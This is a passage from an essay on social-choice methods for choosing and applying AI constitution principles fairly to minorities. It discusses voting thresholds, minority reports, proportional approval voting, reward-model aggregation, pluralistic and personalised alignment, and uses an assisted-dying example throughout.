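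Suppose 30 members want a model to give its opinion on political questions when users ask, and 20 want it to decline. Neither side has the 40 votes it needs, so the model's current behaviour stands, and the side that prefers that behaviour gets what it wants. A developer that foresaw this could present its preferred behaviour as the existing rule. The wording of the question also determines which side needs 40 votes. Supporters of restraint need them if members are asked whether to adopt a principle against political opinions, and supporters of giving opinions need them if members are asked whether to remove that principle.

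A simple majority could choose the default whenever no option reaches 80%. That would prevent the developer from deciding but remove most of the minority's protection, because the 30 would know they could refuse to compromise and still win. To give the minority more protection, each side could propose a second version, with another vote at 80% before the majority rule applied. The 30 would still have the stronger position, but the 20 could offer a version that some of the 30 might accept, such as giving opinions only if the user confirms the request.

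A panel could require 80% support for rules that no user can change and a simple majority for settings that users can change themselves. The higher threshold makes more sense for fixed rules because people who lose the vote cannot undo the rule's effect on their own conversations.

### Minority reports

A minority report lets the losing side explain its position in its own words. The newDemocracy Foundation, which organises citizens' panels in Australia, usually asks for 80% agreement and allows members who disagree to add such a report.

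In South Australia in 2016, a jury of more than 300 citizens considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. The jury reported that two thirds of its members rejected the idea under any circumstances and one third would support it under certain conditions, and it gave both sides' reasons. One of the majority's reasons was that Aboriginal people had not consented. Neither position would have passed under a rule requiring 80% support, but the government could learn from the report how large each side was and what might change the minority's support.

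Members can also use a minority report to raise a subject that organisers kept off the ballot. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly, complained that the facilitators dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the environment. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, replied that the facilitators had to keep members to the county's question. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as a separate appendix. The assembly never voted on these proposals, so a lower threshold or a different ballot would not have helped the members who wrote them.

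A developer cannot train a model on both a constitution and a minority report that contradicts it, so a minority report would not affect the model directly. But it could give the developer a reason to reword a principle, or give the next panel an alternative to vote on. Either is more likely if the developer has to respond to the report. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that Snohomish County Council agreed before the assembly began to respond to its proposals. A developer could make the same commitment to a panel and include minority reports in it.

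Developers could publish vote counts more easily. For a panel of 50 voting on 30 principles, they could also report how many members were outvoted on none, on five or on 25 of them. That would reveal a persistent minority without showing how any individual voted. If ten people were outvoted on at least 25 principles, the developer would know that it had a larger problem than 30 separate disagreements, because the same fifth of the panel was losing most of the votes.

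### Do losing members accept the result?

The votes in British Columbia provide some of the best evidence that outvoted members can accept a result, because at least 17 people later supported a system they had voted against. But they may have done so because they disliked the current system more, rather than because they thought the procedure was fair. Staff also reported that members supported the final report whether or not their own views had prevailed. However, these staff had run the assembly themselves, and their claim is about members in general, not the seven who voted against the recommendation.

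In Snohomish County, most participants told Sanford that the recommendations were a good middle ground. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all, came to see this as "completely not an option", but said the discussions had helped her understand other people's thinking. It is hard to tell how far the other members persuaded her and how far she accepted the limits of the question. Three of the 32 people who came on the first day did not take part in the final vote. If any of them left because they were unhappy, interviews with those who stayed would give too favourable a picture. Another organisation, FIDE North America, will evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. It could help by separately reporting the answers of members who were often outvoted.

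Research on the wider public is less encouraging. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports many experiments on why people accept decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. Most people affected by a model's principles would not have sat on the panel, so they would have missed the discussions that changed Moralez's view and had no chance to write an appendix.

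## Can other voting rules give minorities a fair share of the principles?

Choosing principles from a pool of statements is mathematically the same task as electing a committee from a pool of candidates. Halpern and colleagues made this point about selecting comments on Polis. Organisers can therefore borrow rules designed to give each group of like-minded voters a proportional share of the seats. In the ten-person vote described earlier, such a rule gives the four-person minority two of the five principles instead of none. The main doubt is whether a list chosen this way still makes sense as a set of instructions for a model.

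### Justified representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) defined a minimum standard of fairness for committees in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. If *n* people fill *k* places, an equal share is one place for every *n/k* people. Justified representation therefore requires that if at least *n/k* people all approve the same item, at least one of them approves something on the final list. In the ten-person vote, ten people fill five places, so the requirement applies to any two people who approve the same principle. Approval voting fails it there, because the four people who agree on B1 to B5 get nothing they approve on the final list.

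Organisers can always find a list that meets this standard with a simple procedure. They choose the item with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approves it, and repeat with the people who remain. In the ten-person vote they would choose A1, then B1. Everyone would then have a principle they approve, so the organisers could fill the other three places however they liked. If they added A2, A3 and A4, the four people in the minority would get one principle in five, although they are 40% of the group.

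Justified representation covers every possible set of people, so nobody has to identify the groups in advance. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,002 participants chose 75 principles, so any 14 people who agreed on a statement would have had a claim to representation. Group-aware consensus could overlook a minority of 100 people scattered across both opinion groups, but justified representation would protect them if they agreed on any statement.

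Two stronger standards deal with larger groups. Extended justified representation, also from Aziz and colleagues, requires that if a group is ℓ times as large as *n/k* and agrees on ℓ items, at least one member approves ℓ items on the list. The four people in the minority are twice the minimum size, so they can claim two principles, and the six in the majority can claim three. Only a list of three A and two B principles satisfies both claims.

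*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed balanced justified representation, which assigns each person to one item on the list, dividing people as evenly as possible among the items. No group of *n/k* people may all rate some other item above a certain level while rating their assigned items below it. A list of four A principles and one B principle fails this test. Each principle must have two people, so eight people are assigned to A principles, but only six approve them. At least two members of the minority are therefore assigned to principles they reject, although they approve B2.

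The number of places needed to meet the basic standard, justified representation, depends on how voters' opinions are related. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) studies a model in which every voter approves each candidate independently, with the same probability. In that model, with ten places and many voters, almost any four candidates satisfy the standard, so the other six places can go to anyone. But the model leaves out the correlated opinions that create persistent minorities. If voters instead form ten equal blocs with no candidates in common, each bloc must get one of the ten places.

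### Proportional approval voting

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a rule in 1895 that meets the extended standard. Under proportional approval voting, the first item on the list that a person approves adds 1 to the list's score, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/3, and so on. The score of a list *W* is

PAV(*W*) = ∑ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*jᵢ*), taken over every person *i*

where *jᵢ* is the number of items on the list that person *i* approves. Someone who approves none adds 0. The list with the highest score wins.

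| List | Score from the six | Score from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five A | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Four A, one B | 12.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Three A, two B | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Two A, three B | 9 | 7.3 | 16.3 |

Replacing the fourth A principle with a second B principle takes a quarter of a point from each of the six people, or 1.5 in total, and gives half a point to each of the four people, or 2 in total. Replacing the third A principle with a third B principle would subtract 2 points and add only about 1.3, so the score is highest with three A principles and two B principles.

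When the minority gains, the majority gets fewer of the principles it approves of. When Halpern and colleagues tested a version of this rule on the two combined Reddit forums, the share of voters who approved at least seven of the ten chosen comments fell from about 60% under approval voting to about 40%.

Finding the best list is computationally hard when there are many candidates. Sweden briefly used a shortcut in the early 1900s that adds one candidate at a time, but Aziz and colleagues showed that it can violate even basic justified representation. A better shortcut starts with any complete list and keeps swapping candidates as long as each swap raises the score by enough, which preserves the extended guarantee.

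Participants may find another rule, the method of equal shares, easier to follow. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which gives everyone the same budget to spend on principles they approve. In the ten-person vote, each principle costs one place and each person has half a place to spend. The six people who approve the A principles can buy three of them, spending a sixth of a place each per principle. The four who approve the B principles can buy two, spending a quarter each per principle. This comes close to Christiano's ideal of equality that people can see, because each person can check that they had the same budget as everyone else.

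Proportional rules also count the principles that everyone approves toward each group's share. If all ten people approve the honesty principle, proportional approval voting selects honesty, three A principles and one B principle. The four B supporters then approve two of the five selected principles, which matches their share of the group, but only one of the four disputed ones.

This gives people a reason to hide what they support. If two of the four pretended not to care about honesty, the rule would select honesty, two A principles and two B principles. The minority would gain a principle and still get honesty. If all four did the same, honesty would have no more recorded support than any A principle and might not be selected.

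### Bridging and proportional selection

Group-aware consensus is a form of bridging, which favours statements that people approve across groups that usually disagree. As explained earlier, it would adopt none of the principles in the ten-person vote if the two camps were its opinion groups. Proportional approval voting fills all five places, even though each principle has at least one voter who rejects it or doesn't care about it. Bridging therefore suits a minority that mainly fears what the majority might impose, while a minority that needs the model to change has more to gain from a proportional rule.

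Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that bridging can also favour people in the middle. In their example, a website picks three comments for six users, three in a red group and three in a blue group. The three comments with the best support across both groups all appeal to the same two users, one from each group. The other two red users agree on a comment, as do the other two blue users, but neither pair gets a comment it supports. The researchers compare this to a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams that promotes only posts about a player who once played for both.

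Their solution is to choose the highest-scoring list among those that satisfy justified representation, where the score could measure bridging, civility or popularity. In tests on comments about American campus protests, this represented more people without making the selected comments noticeably worse on other measures, partly because the constraint is easy to satisfy. Hafid and colleagues note that when Revel and colleagues selected eight comments, one or two were typically enough to satisfy it, so about three quarters of the list came with no guarantee of representation.

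Hafid and colleagues compared these approaches using American discussions about protests, in which 105 to 307 people had given opinions and voted on some of each other's. Software estimated the missing votes. The researchers counted anyone who approved none of the selected opinions as unrepresented. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions left as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, and sometimes more. Bridging did better than popularity. Rules based on justified representation did best when only a few opinions were selected, especially a new version that also avoids near-duplicates. With longer selections, a method that spread its choices across the range of opinion could do as well or better.

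They repeated the comparison on British data from the Habermas Machine's online assembly, where the votes were complete. Popularity did best when they selected one opinion but fell behind when they selected two or more. They couldn't test bridging because the public data did not include participants' politics. The British data are also a weak check on the American results, since each of the 174 groups had just five people and five opinions.

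The results apply better to a short summary than to a constitution. On a list of 75 principles, nearly everyone would approve at least one, so almost nobody would count as unrepresented under any of these methods. For a long list, the number of principles each person approves matters more, as in the Reddit test. The opinions these rules selected had about as much support across political groups as the most popular ones, but less than those selected by bridging.

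### When people vote on only a few statements

All of these rules require data on which people approve the same items, but most participants never see most of the statements. In a Polis discussion about regulating ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of about 11 each.

Suppose organisers must choose two of three statements. Half the public approves only the first, and the other half approves the second and third. Each statement has 50% support, but a fair list must include the first, because otherwise half the public gets nothing. If nobody votes on more than one statement, organisers cannot tell that the second and third have the same supporters, so they can only guess. Choosing two at random would leave out the first statement a third of the time.

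Organisers can decide in advance which statements each person will see. Halpern and colleagues proved that in this case, for some lengths of list, the number of participants needed to guarantee justified representation grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many people.

Their solution is to let earlier votes determine what later participants see. The software keeps a provisional list, shows newcomers that list and some other statements, and swaps a listed statement for another when the votes suggest this would raise the proportional score. The number of participants required then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. In simulations based on 13 Polis discussions, with each person voting on 20 comments, the best version met the researchers' benchmark for fair representation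 in 83% of cases. Approval voting met it in 62%, even though it had everyone's votes on every comment.

The method would not have worked for Anthropic's experiment without changes. The proof requires each person to vote on more statements than the final list contains, but Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each for a list of 75 principles. Organisers would have to shorten the list or ask each person for at least twice as many votes. They would also need a deadline for new statements, because a statement added late may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover its supporters.

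### Statements written by a language model

A group can claim a place only if the pool contains a statement that all its members approve. If nobody has written such a statement, or a moderator has removed it, a proportional rule cannot help the group. Fish and colleagues therefore had a language model write new statements.

Their process uses the model for two tasks: writing a statement that a given number of people will rate as highly as possible, and predicting how each person would rate it. To represent 100 people with five statements, the process looks for the statement that will most please some group of 20. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats these steps with the other 80. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model performed both tasks perfectly, the resulting list would satisfy balanced justified representation against every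 statement anyone could write.

GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used clustering software for that step and used the model only to write the statements. For pairs of ratings that differed, the model correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time.

In August 2024 the researchers tested the process on abortion, using written answers from 100 Americans. Three of the five resulting statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but wanted it to remain legal in cases of special hardship. They showed the statements to another 100 people and matched 20 people to each one to make the ratings as high as possible. In this second group, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the middle of the scale.

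Much of this success may come from the model and the matching rather than the guarantee. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The proportional list did hold up better against rival statements, as the largest group that could have objected to it in favour of a statement from the other list had five people, compared with nine for the simpler method. Neither group was close to the 20 people needed to break the balanced standard.

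In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine are entitled to nine tenths of the words. They proved that this guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They tested the system on three sets of drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The system scored higher than four simpler methods on all four datasets, but the ratings came from GPT-4o, not from the people whose opinions were summarised.

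Both papers are about describing opinion. Boehmer and colleagues say their work is meant at most to inform decisions, not to automate them. In the abortion trial, each person needed one statement that expressed their whole view, and it didn't matter if they hated the other four, but a person whose chatbot follows a constitution has to live with all of its principles.

### Principles that contradict each other

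A parliament can include both socialists and conservatives because its members go on to debate and vote. Principles can't do that, so a list that represents everyone may leave it unclear what a model should do. *C3AI* (2025) lists some of the most disputed statements from Anthropic's experiment, including the opposing pair on individual liberty and the common good that group-aware consensus excluded. Under a proportional rule with 75 places, each of the two could have made the list with the support of a fairly small group, leaving the conflict between them to be resolved in training.

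The objection does not apply to every disagreement. Often a minority wants something that the majority hasn't thought about, such as the former prisoners' rule about consulting a lawyer before consulting a parole officer. That rule takes up a place on the list but doesn't contradict anything the majority is likely to want. In the ten-person vote, the A and B principles could all be of this kind.

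Where principles conflict, organisers could consider only lists of compatible principles and choose among them proportionally. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) works out what a group can claim when some choices rule out others. In its basic definition, a group of *s* people out of *n* deserves ℓ items if, for every proposal with fewer than ℓ(*n* − *s*)/*s* items, the group can, without creating a conflict, add ℓ items that all its members approve. This size limit reflects how many people are outside the group.

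Suppose 100 people split into the same two camps, 60 to 40, on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. The 40 can claim four answers. To contest that claim, the others may propose answers to at most five questions, which leaves at least five open, enough for those four. But if there is only one question, the 40 can claim nothing, because the 60 may propose their own answer and leave no room. A minority is therefore entitled to win some of the questions, but not to have its answer included alongside the majority's opposite answer to the same question.

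Masařík and colleagues proved that a list satisfying this definition always exists. But proportional approval voting reliably meets their standards only if making room for one principle never requires removing more than one other. This condition holds for separate yes-or-no questions but not for linked ones, such as the three principles about medicine doses discussed earlier. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) adapts justified representation to linked questions of this kind.

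Somebody must still decide which principles are incompatible, and few contradict each other directly. Two more of the disputed principles in *C3AI* are protecting free speech, even when content is offensive, and making the user feel comfortable. A model can follow both in most conversations, but not when a user asks to hear an offensive joke. Banning every pair that might ever conflict would leave organisers mainly with the vague principles that consensus rules already produce, while banning only direct contradictions would leave many conflicts unresolved. The rule also doesn't ensure that a minority wins the questions it cares about most.

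Another reply is to use proportional rules to decide what a panel discusses, and a different rule to decide what it adopts. Contradictory proposals are useful on an agenda, since the panel meets to resolve them. If 100 members chose 20 proposals to discuss under a rule that satisfies justified representation, then whenever five members all approved the same proposal, the agenda would include something at least one of them approved. This approach is also the closest to what researchers have tested, because Halpern, Fish, Hafid and their colleagues all selected statements to represent a range of opinion. It protects minorities from being ignored, but a majority could still reject every proposal it disliked.

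Finally, a constitution can contain conflicting principles if it says which one takes priority. The regional-language speakers' compromise could be written this way, as an exception to answering in the national language. But priorities can also cancel a minority's share. If the majority ranks every B principle below every A principle, the minority still has two of the five places but loses whenever an A principle and a B principle conflict. A fair process would have to divide priority as well as places. Masařík and colleagues show how to treat a ranking as a set of choices between pairs, but rankings lack the simple structure that proportional approval voting needs.

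Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. People would rank a model's responses and explain each ranking by how well the responses satisfied principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses under each principle separately and then to combine the ratings. The model would then have an answer even when principles conflicted, but that answer would depend on how much weight each principle received. People would disagree about those weights too, so the system would again need a fair way to combine their views.

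### Could a small group insert a hateful principle?

A rule that lets 14 people out of 1,002 claim a place for a principle would do the same for 14 people who want a model to insult immigrants, because justified representation does not depend on what a principle says or how many people oppose it. Majority rule and group-aware consensus would both easily keep that principle out.

Part of the trouble is that approval ballots, as noted earlier, don't separate opposition from indifference. Kraiczy and colleagues, who mention Anthropic's experiment as one use for their work, give an example in which 100 voters fill ten places. Sixty voters approve 17 candidates, and the other 40 strongly object to seven of those but don't mind the other ten. A rule that counts only approvals might fill the majority's share of places from those seven, although the majority would be just as happy with the other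 ten. Recording votes against candidates would prevent this harm without leaving anyone worse off.

The researchers propose two ways to count such votes. One treats keeping out a principle a person opposes as equal to getting one they want. If each camp in the ten-person vote opposed all of the other's principles, proportional approval voting adapted in this way would give three A and two B principles the same score as one A principle alone, because adding one principle from each side gives everyone one they want and one they oppose. Under this approach, people can also waste influence by opposing principles that had no chance of winning.

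The other approach separates a person's right to representation from their right to object. Under the method of equal shares, opponents of a principle impose a "virtual tax" that raises its price. In an experiment the size of Anthropic's, 14 supporters have a combined budget for just over one place, so even a small tax would stop them from buying a hateful principle. A hundred supporters would have a budget for about 7.5 places, so they could still buy it unless the tax was heavy, though they would have less left for other principles.

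The tax depends on how many people object, not on why they object. If equally many people objected to each, it would raise the price of a principle that the model should treat a despised religion fairly by as much as one that the model should mock that religion. A tax heavy enough to stop every hateful proposal from a large group would also stop reasonable proposals from unpopular minorities, who most need a proportional rule. Organisers would therefore have to exclude hateful principles by their content, for example by screening proposals against a list of basic rights before the vote. They would then face Waldron's objection that people disagree about what those rights require.

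## Can one model serve people who reject some of its principles?

A vote on which principles go into a constitution doesn't determine how a model will apply them. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the single idea of doing what is good for humanity. They acknowledged that the model had to interpret this idea itself, and that its interpretation would depend on the culture, language and period of its training text.

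Suppose someone in a country where assisted dying is legal has a terminally ill father who wants help applying for it, and they ask a chatbot whether to help him. The model's constitution requires it to respect people's choices and to protect human life. Both principles may have had 90% support, but they conflict in this case, and people who voted for both could still disagree about the answer.

### How training combines people's judgements

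Training on human ratings amounts to a second vote, this time on responses. Suppose 100 raters compare three responses to the request. The supportive response says that helping is reasonable and explains how to apply. The opposing response advises against it and recommends palliative care. The balanced response gives the arguments on both sides and explains both options. Sixty raters rank the supportive response first, the balanced one second and the opposing one last, and the other 40 rank them in reverse.

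Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

where *u* is a response's score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. The reason is fairly simple. In the best fit, each response's predicted average share matches its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share. The result assumes plentiful data and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of alignment and social choice, describe proofs that with a more restricted model, the scores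 can even reverse a preference that every rater shares.

The table shows the Borda counts for the three responses before and after the developer adds a vague version of the balanced response. Every rater prefers the balanced response to the vague one, but still ranks the vague one above the other camp's favourite.

| Response | Borda count with three responses | Borda count with four |
|---|---|---|
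| Supportive | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 50% | 67% |
| Opposing | 40% | 40% |
| Vague | – | 33% |

The supportive response, which the majority favours, wins when there are three responses, but the balanced response wins when there are four. This is because all 100 raters prefer the balanced response to the vague one, while only 60 prefer the supportive response to the vague one. If 70 raters had favoured the supportive response, it would have scored 70% and won in both cases. In this example, the balanced response wins only if there are four responses and the majority is smaller than two thirds.

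Borda scoring therefore helps a minority when raters see an acceptable compromise and enough other responses to show how widely people accept it. With only two responses, it is the same as majority rule. Halpern and colleagues add that divisive responses score lower under Borda, which can favour bland answers. This gives a minority some protection from the majority's favourite, but the minority's own favourite is also likely to score badly.

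Training on pooled ratings can also hurt a minority with a strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Because training gives each comparison between answers the same weight, however much depends on it, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

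If each rater makes only one comparison, developers can't tell strong disagreement from indifference. An even split between two responses could mean that each half of the raters hates the other half's choice, or that nobody minds which response they get. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

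The result also depends on which responses are compared. Developers generate them with a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer. If the model added three paraphrases of the supportive response, and raters had no preference among the versions, the supportive response would overtake the balanced one by 55% to 53%. Giving less weight to responses that resemble many others would reduce this effect, but someone must decide what counts as similar. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60 falsely ranked the balanced response below the vague one, their favourite would win.

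Some developers record only which response the majority preferred in each comparison. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. The supportive response wins every comparison by 60 to 40, so the minority loses the protection that Borda scoring gave it.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, would welcome that result. They fault Borda scoring because it can pass over the majority's favourite. In their example, three of five people put blue first, but red wins by seven points to six because nobody ranks red last. They recommend a method that always gives the response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the leading responses. That method would give the supportive response every time.

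Random choice is useful when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can match all three results, because A would have to score higher than itself. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a scoring model can encounter more of these cycles when it distinguishes responses more finely. A more detailed model therefore doesn't remove the need to decide whose preferences to override.

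Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range would indicate that raters disagree, and the developer could then avoid responses that some raters score very low. The method worked when the researchers mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, but that experiment did not involve groups of people with different values.

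### Answering in proportion to opinion

Training normally makes a model favour the highest-scoring response, so a narrow majority can determine nearly every answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which a model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who support it.

People who rank the same response first form a group. If a group makes up a share *w* of the population, the model must give the group's favourite response with probability at least α*w*, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, a group that makes up 40% of the population gets its favourite response at least 40% of the time. The guarantee depends only on people's first choices.

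Training data rarely shows who belongs to which group, so the method estimates the largest size each group could be. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the response's support in its worst comparison. In the assisted dying example, these limits are 60% for the supportive response, 40% for the opposing one, 40% for the balanced one and zero for the vague one. They add up to 140%, so the method divides each by 1.4:

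| Response | Share who rank it first | Estimated upper limit | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Opposing | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| Balanced | 0% | 40% | 29% |
| Vague | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The opposing group gets 71% of its proportional share. Nobody ranks the balanced response first, but it gets the same probability as the opposing one because the comparisons would look identical if 40% of people ranked it first. Kim and colleagues proved that no method relying on such comparisons can avoid this uncertainty. With *M* possible responses, no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share, which is a tenth when there are 20 responses.

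The 40 opponents could get their favourite response more often by lying. If they claimed to prefer the supportive response to the balanced one, the estimate for the balanced response would fall to zero and the model would give their favourite 40% of the time. They couldn't raise that share any further, because the method limits how much a group can gain from misreporting its preferences.

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With standard training, people preferred the recommendations to a random film 78% of the time, but at least one group never got its favourite. The proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time. Developers can adjust a setting to get results between these two.

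The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. The worst-represented group got about 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a standard method. In a test with ordinary prompts, the figure rose from 38% to 50% for preferences about style but only from 13% to 14% for preferences about expertise. GPT-4.1 both supplied those preferences and classified the answers, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would represent real minorities.

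The main drawback is that the answer depends on chance. Two sisters who ask about the same father could get opposite advice, and someone who dislikes an answer can ask again until they get another. The choice of response also doesn't depend on who is asking. If users are divided in the same way as the raters, only 37% get the response they rank first, compared with 60% if the model always gives the supportive one. More users see the minority's view, but many of them reject it. This variety is hard to defend when a person's death may depend on the answer, though it may be welcome in film recommendations.

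### Deciding by cases

Caputo would ask people to judge how principles apply, as well as which ones they support. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a town that bans vehicles from a park. The ban obviously covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, an ambulance or a military truck mounted as a memorial. Judges settle such questions as they arise, and their past decisions guide later ones.

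Caputo also uses Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. When a participant chose a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might be applied, and the participant would mark those that matched what they had in mind. Organisers would then look for cases where people agreed despite having chosen different principles.

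This might reveal some common ground on assisted dying. Someone who puts personal choice first and someone who puts protecting life first might both want the model to state the law accurately, mention palliative care and ask whether anyone is pressuring the father. The first worries that pressure would make the choice less free, and the second that it would lead to an avoidable death. They would probably still disagree about whether the model should help complete the application, and if organisers settled that by majority vote, the same minority could lose again.

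The strongest objection is that when people agree for different reasons, their agreement gives a model little guidance in the next case. If the father says that nobody is pressuring him, the first person has no further concern, but the second may want the model to keep suggesting alternatives. Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary rating data. A user told a chatbot about "a flurk in my glooben", and a rater preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model could easily conclude that people like detail, but the rater had explained that the shorter response seemed dismissive.

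Asking people for their reasons would help, although it would also bring back some of the disagreement that Sunstein's approach is meant to avoid. Caputo also acknowledges that a language model may generate mostly typical cases and miss the unusual ones where a principle's meaning is most uncertain, and that organisers would need rules for deciding which earlier decisions count as precedents. In some existing systems, experts choose which details to vary between cases, such as the user's age. Caputo objects that this excludes the concerns of groups not represented among the experts.

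### Protected rights and rules for conflicts

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo proposes placing some principles above the rest. The proposal draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought political decisions should mostly respect majority opinion, but much less when serious constitutional rights are at stake. A model would need similar higher-order principles to determine which of two conflicting principles should prevail, and Caputo wants them to include protections for minorities.

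Two such protections might apply to assisted dying: a model must not press anyone to end their life, and it must not withhold accurate information about a lawful choice because other people disapprove of it. The supportive response would break the first rule if it encouraged the user to persuade a reluctant father, and the opposing response would break the second if it concealed how to apply. Each side would have some protection that didn't depend on the size of its vote, though neither would get everything it wanted.

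Waldron's objection, that people also disagree about rights, is the strongest one here. Opponents might claim that the right to life forbids any assistance, while supporters might claim that a dying man has a right to practical help. Choosing which principles to protect reopens the dispute, and losing it then does more damage because ordinary votes can't correct the result. Rights therefore work best when people accept the right and disagree only about whether a majority may override it.

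Caputo admits that it is also unclear how to make a model follow such a ranking. The original constitutional method draws one principle at random for each comparison, so if a developer just added a higher-order principle to Anthropic's 75 public ones, it would affect about one comparison in 76. To give it priority, the developer would have to apply it to every comparison where it was relevant, and would need a way to judge relevance.

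That judgement may be hard to inspect. Dworkin conceded that judges balance their principles by "feel or instinct rather than analysis". Caputo suggests showing participants cases in which principles conflict and using their decisions to teach the model which principle should prevail. This would make the ranking less vague, but if the majority decided those cases, the protections would again depend on the majority.

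### Answers that present several views

A model could also set out the main positions instead of choosing one. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend judging such answers by coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold five views and a model presents four, three of which people actually hold, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. A model could improve its coverage by listing every possible position, but its validity would fall.

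For the user with the dying father, the result would resemble the balanced response that both camps ranked second. It could explain why some people see helping as an act of love, why others believe it is wrong to help end a life, and why some would first make sure the father's pain and depression had been treated. Opponents, though outnumbered, would see their position presented as one that thoughtful people hold.

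The strongest objection is that a model sometimes has to act. It can describe three opinions in one answer, but an AI agent asked to submit the father's application must either submit it or not. Someone also has to decide which views are acceptable enough to include. And a person who regards assisted dying as killing may object to a balanced answer because it presents assisted dying as one reasonable option among several, which is the very claim they reject.

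Some evidence suggests that training can broaden a model's answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to give several perspectives covered more of them, and more accurately, than a model that was only prompted to do so. The trained model also did better than Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines several models. Software scored the answers, so the result doesn't show that people who hold minority views would recognise their position in them.

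### Personalised models and models for communities

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each user wants. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be too direct for the 40%. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that doesn't suit them on any of the three. Personalisation can help people who are repeatedly in the minority without making the model worse for the majority.

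Training a separate model for every user would require too much data from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead learn a few common patterns of preference and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of that user's choices. These methods can still favor the majority, because most of the data comes from it. *PAFO* (2026) therefore continues training a copy of the scoring model on data from the minority alone. This requires the developer to know during training who belongs to the minority.

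Developers can also build models for whole communities, as CIP did with journalists and former prisoners. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes an earlier system that combines the outputs of several community models, weighted by each community's share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can represent a community that has no model. If every model counts equally, splitting one community's model into two increases that community's influence. Each community also has dissenters, whom its model may serve badly.

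The strongest objection to personalisation is that a user's settings can affect people who never chose them. In the assisted dying example, the father has the most at stake, but his child chooses the settings. A child who opposes assisted dying could use a chatbot that never explains how to apply, and one who wants to inherit could use a chatbot that never asks whether the father is being pressured.

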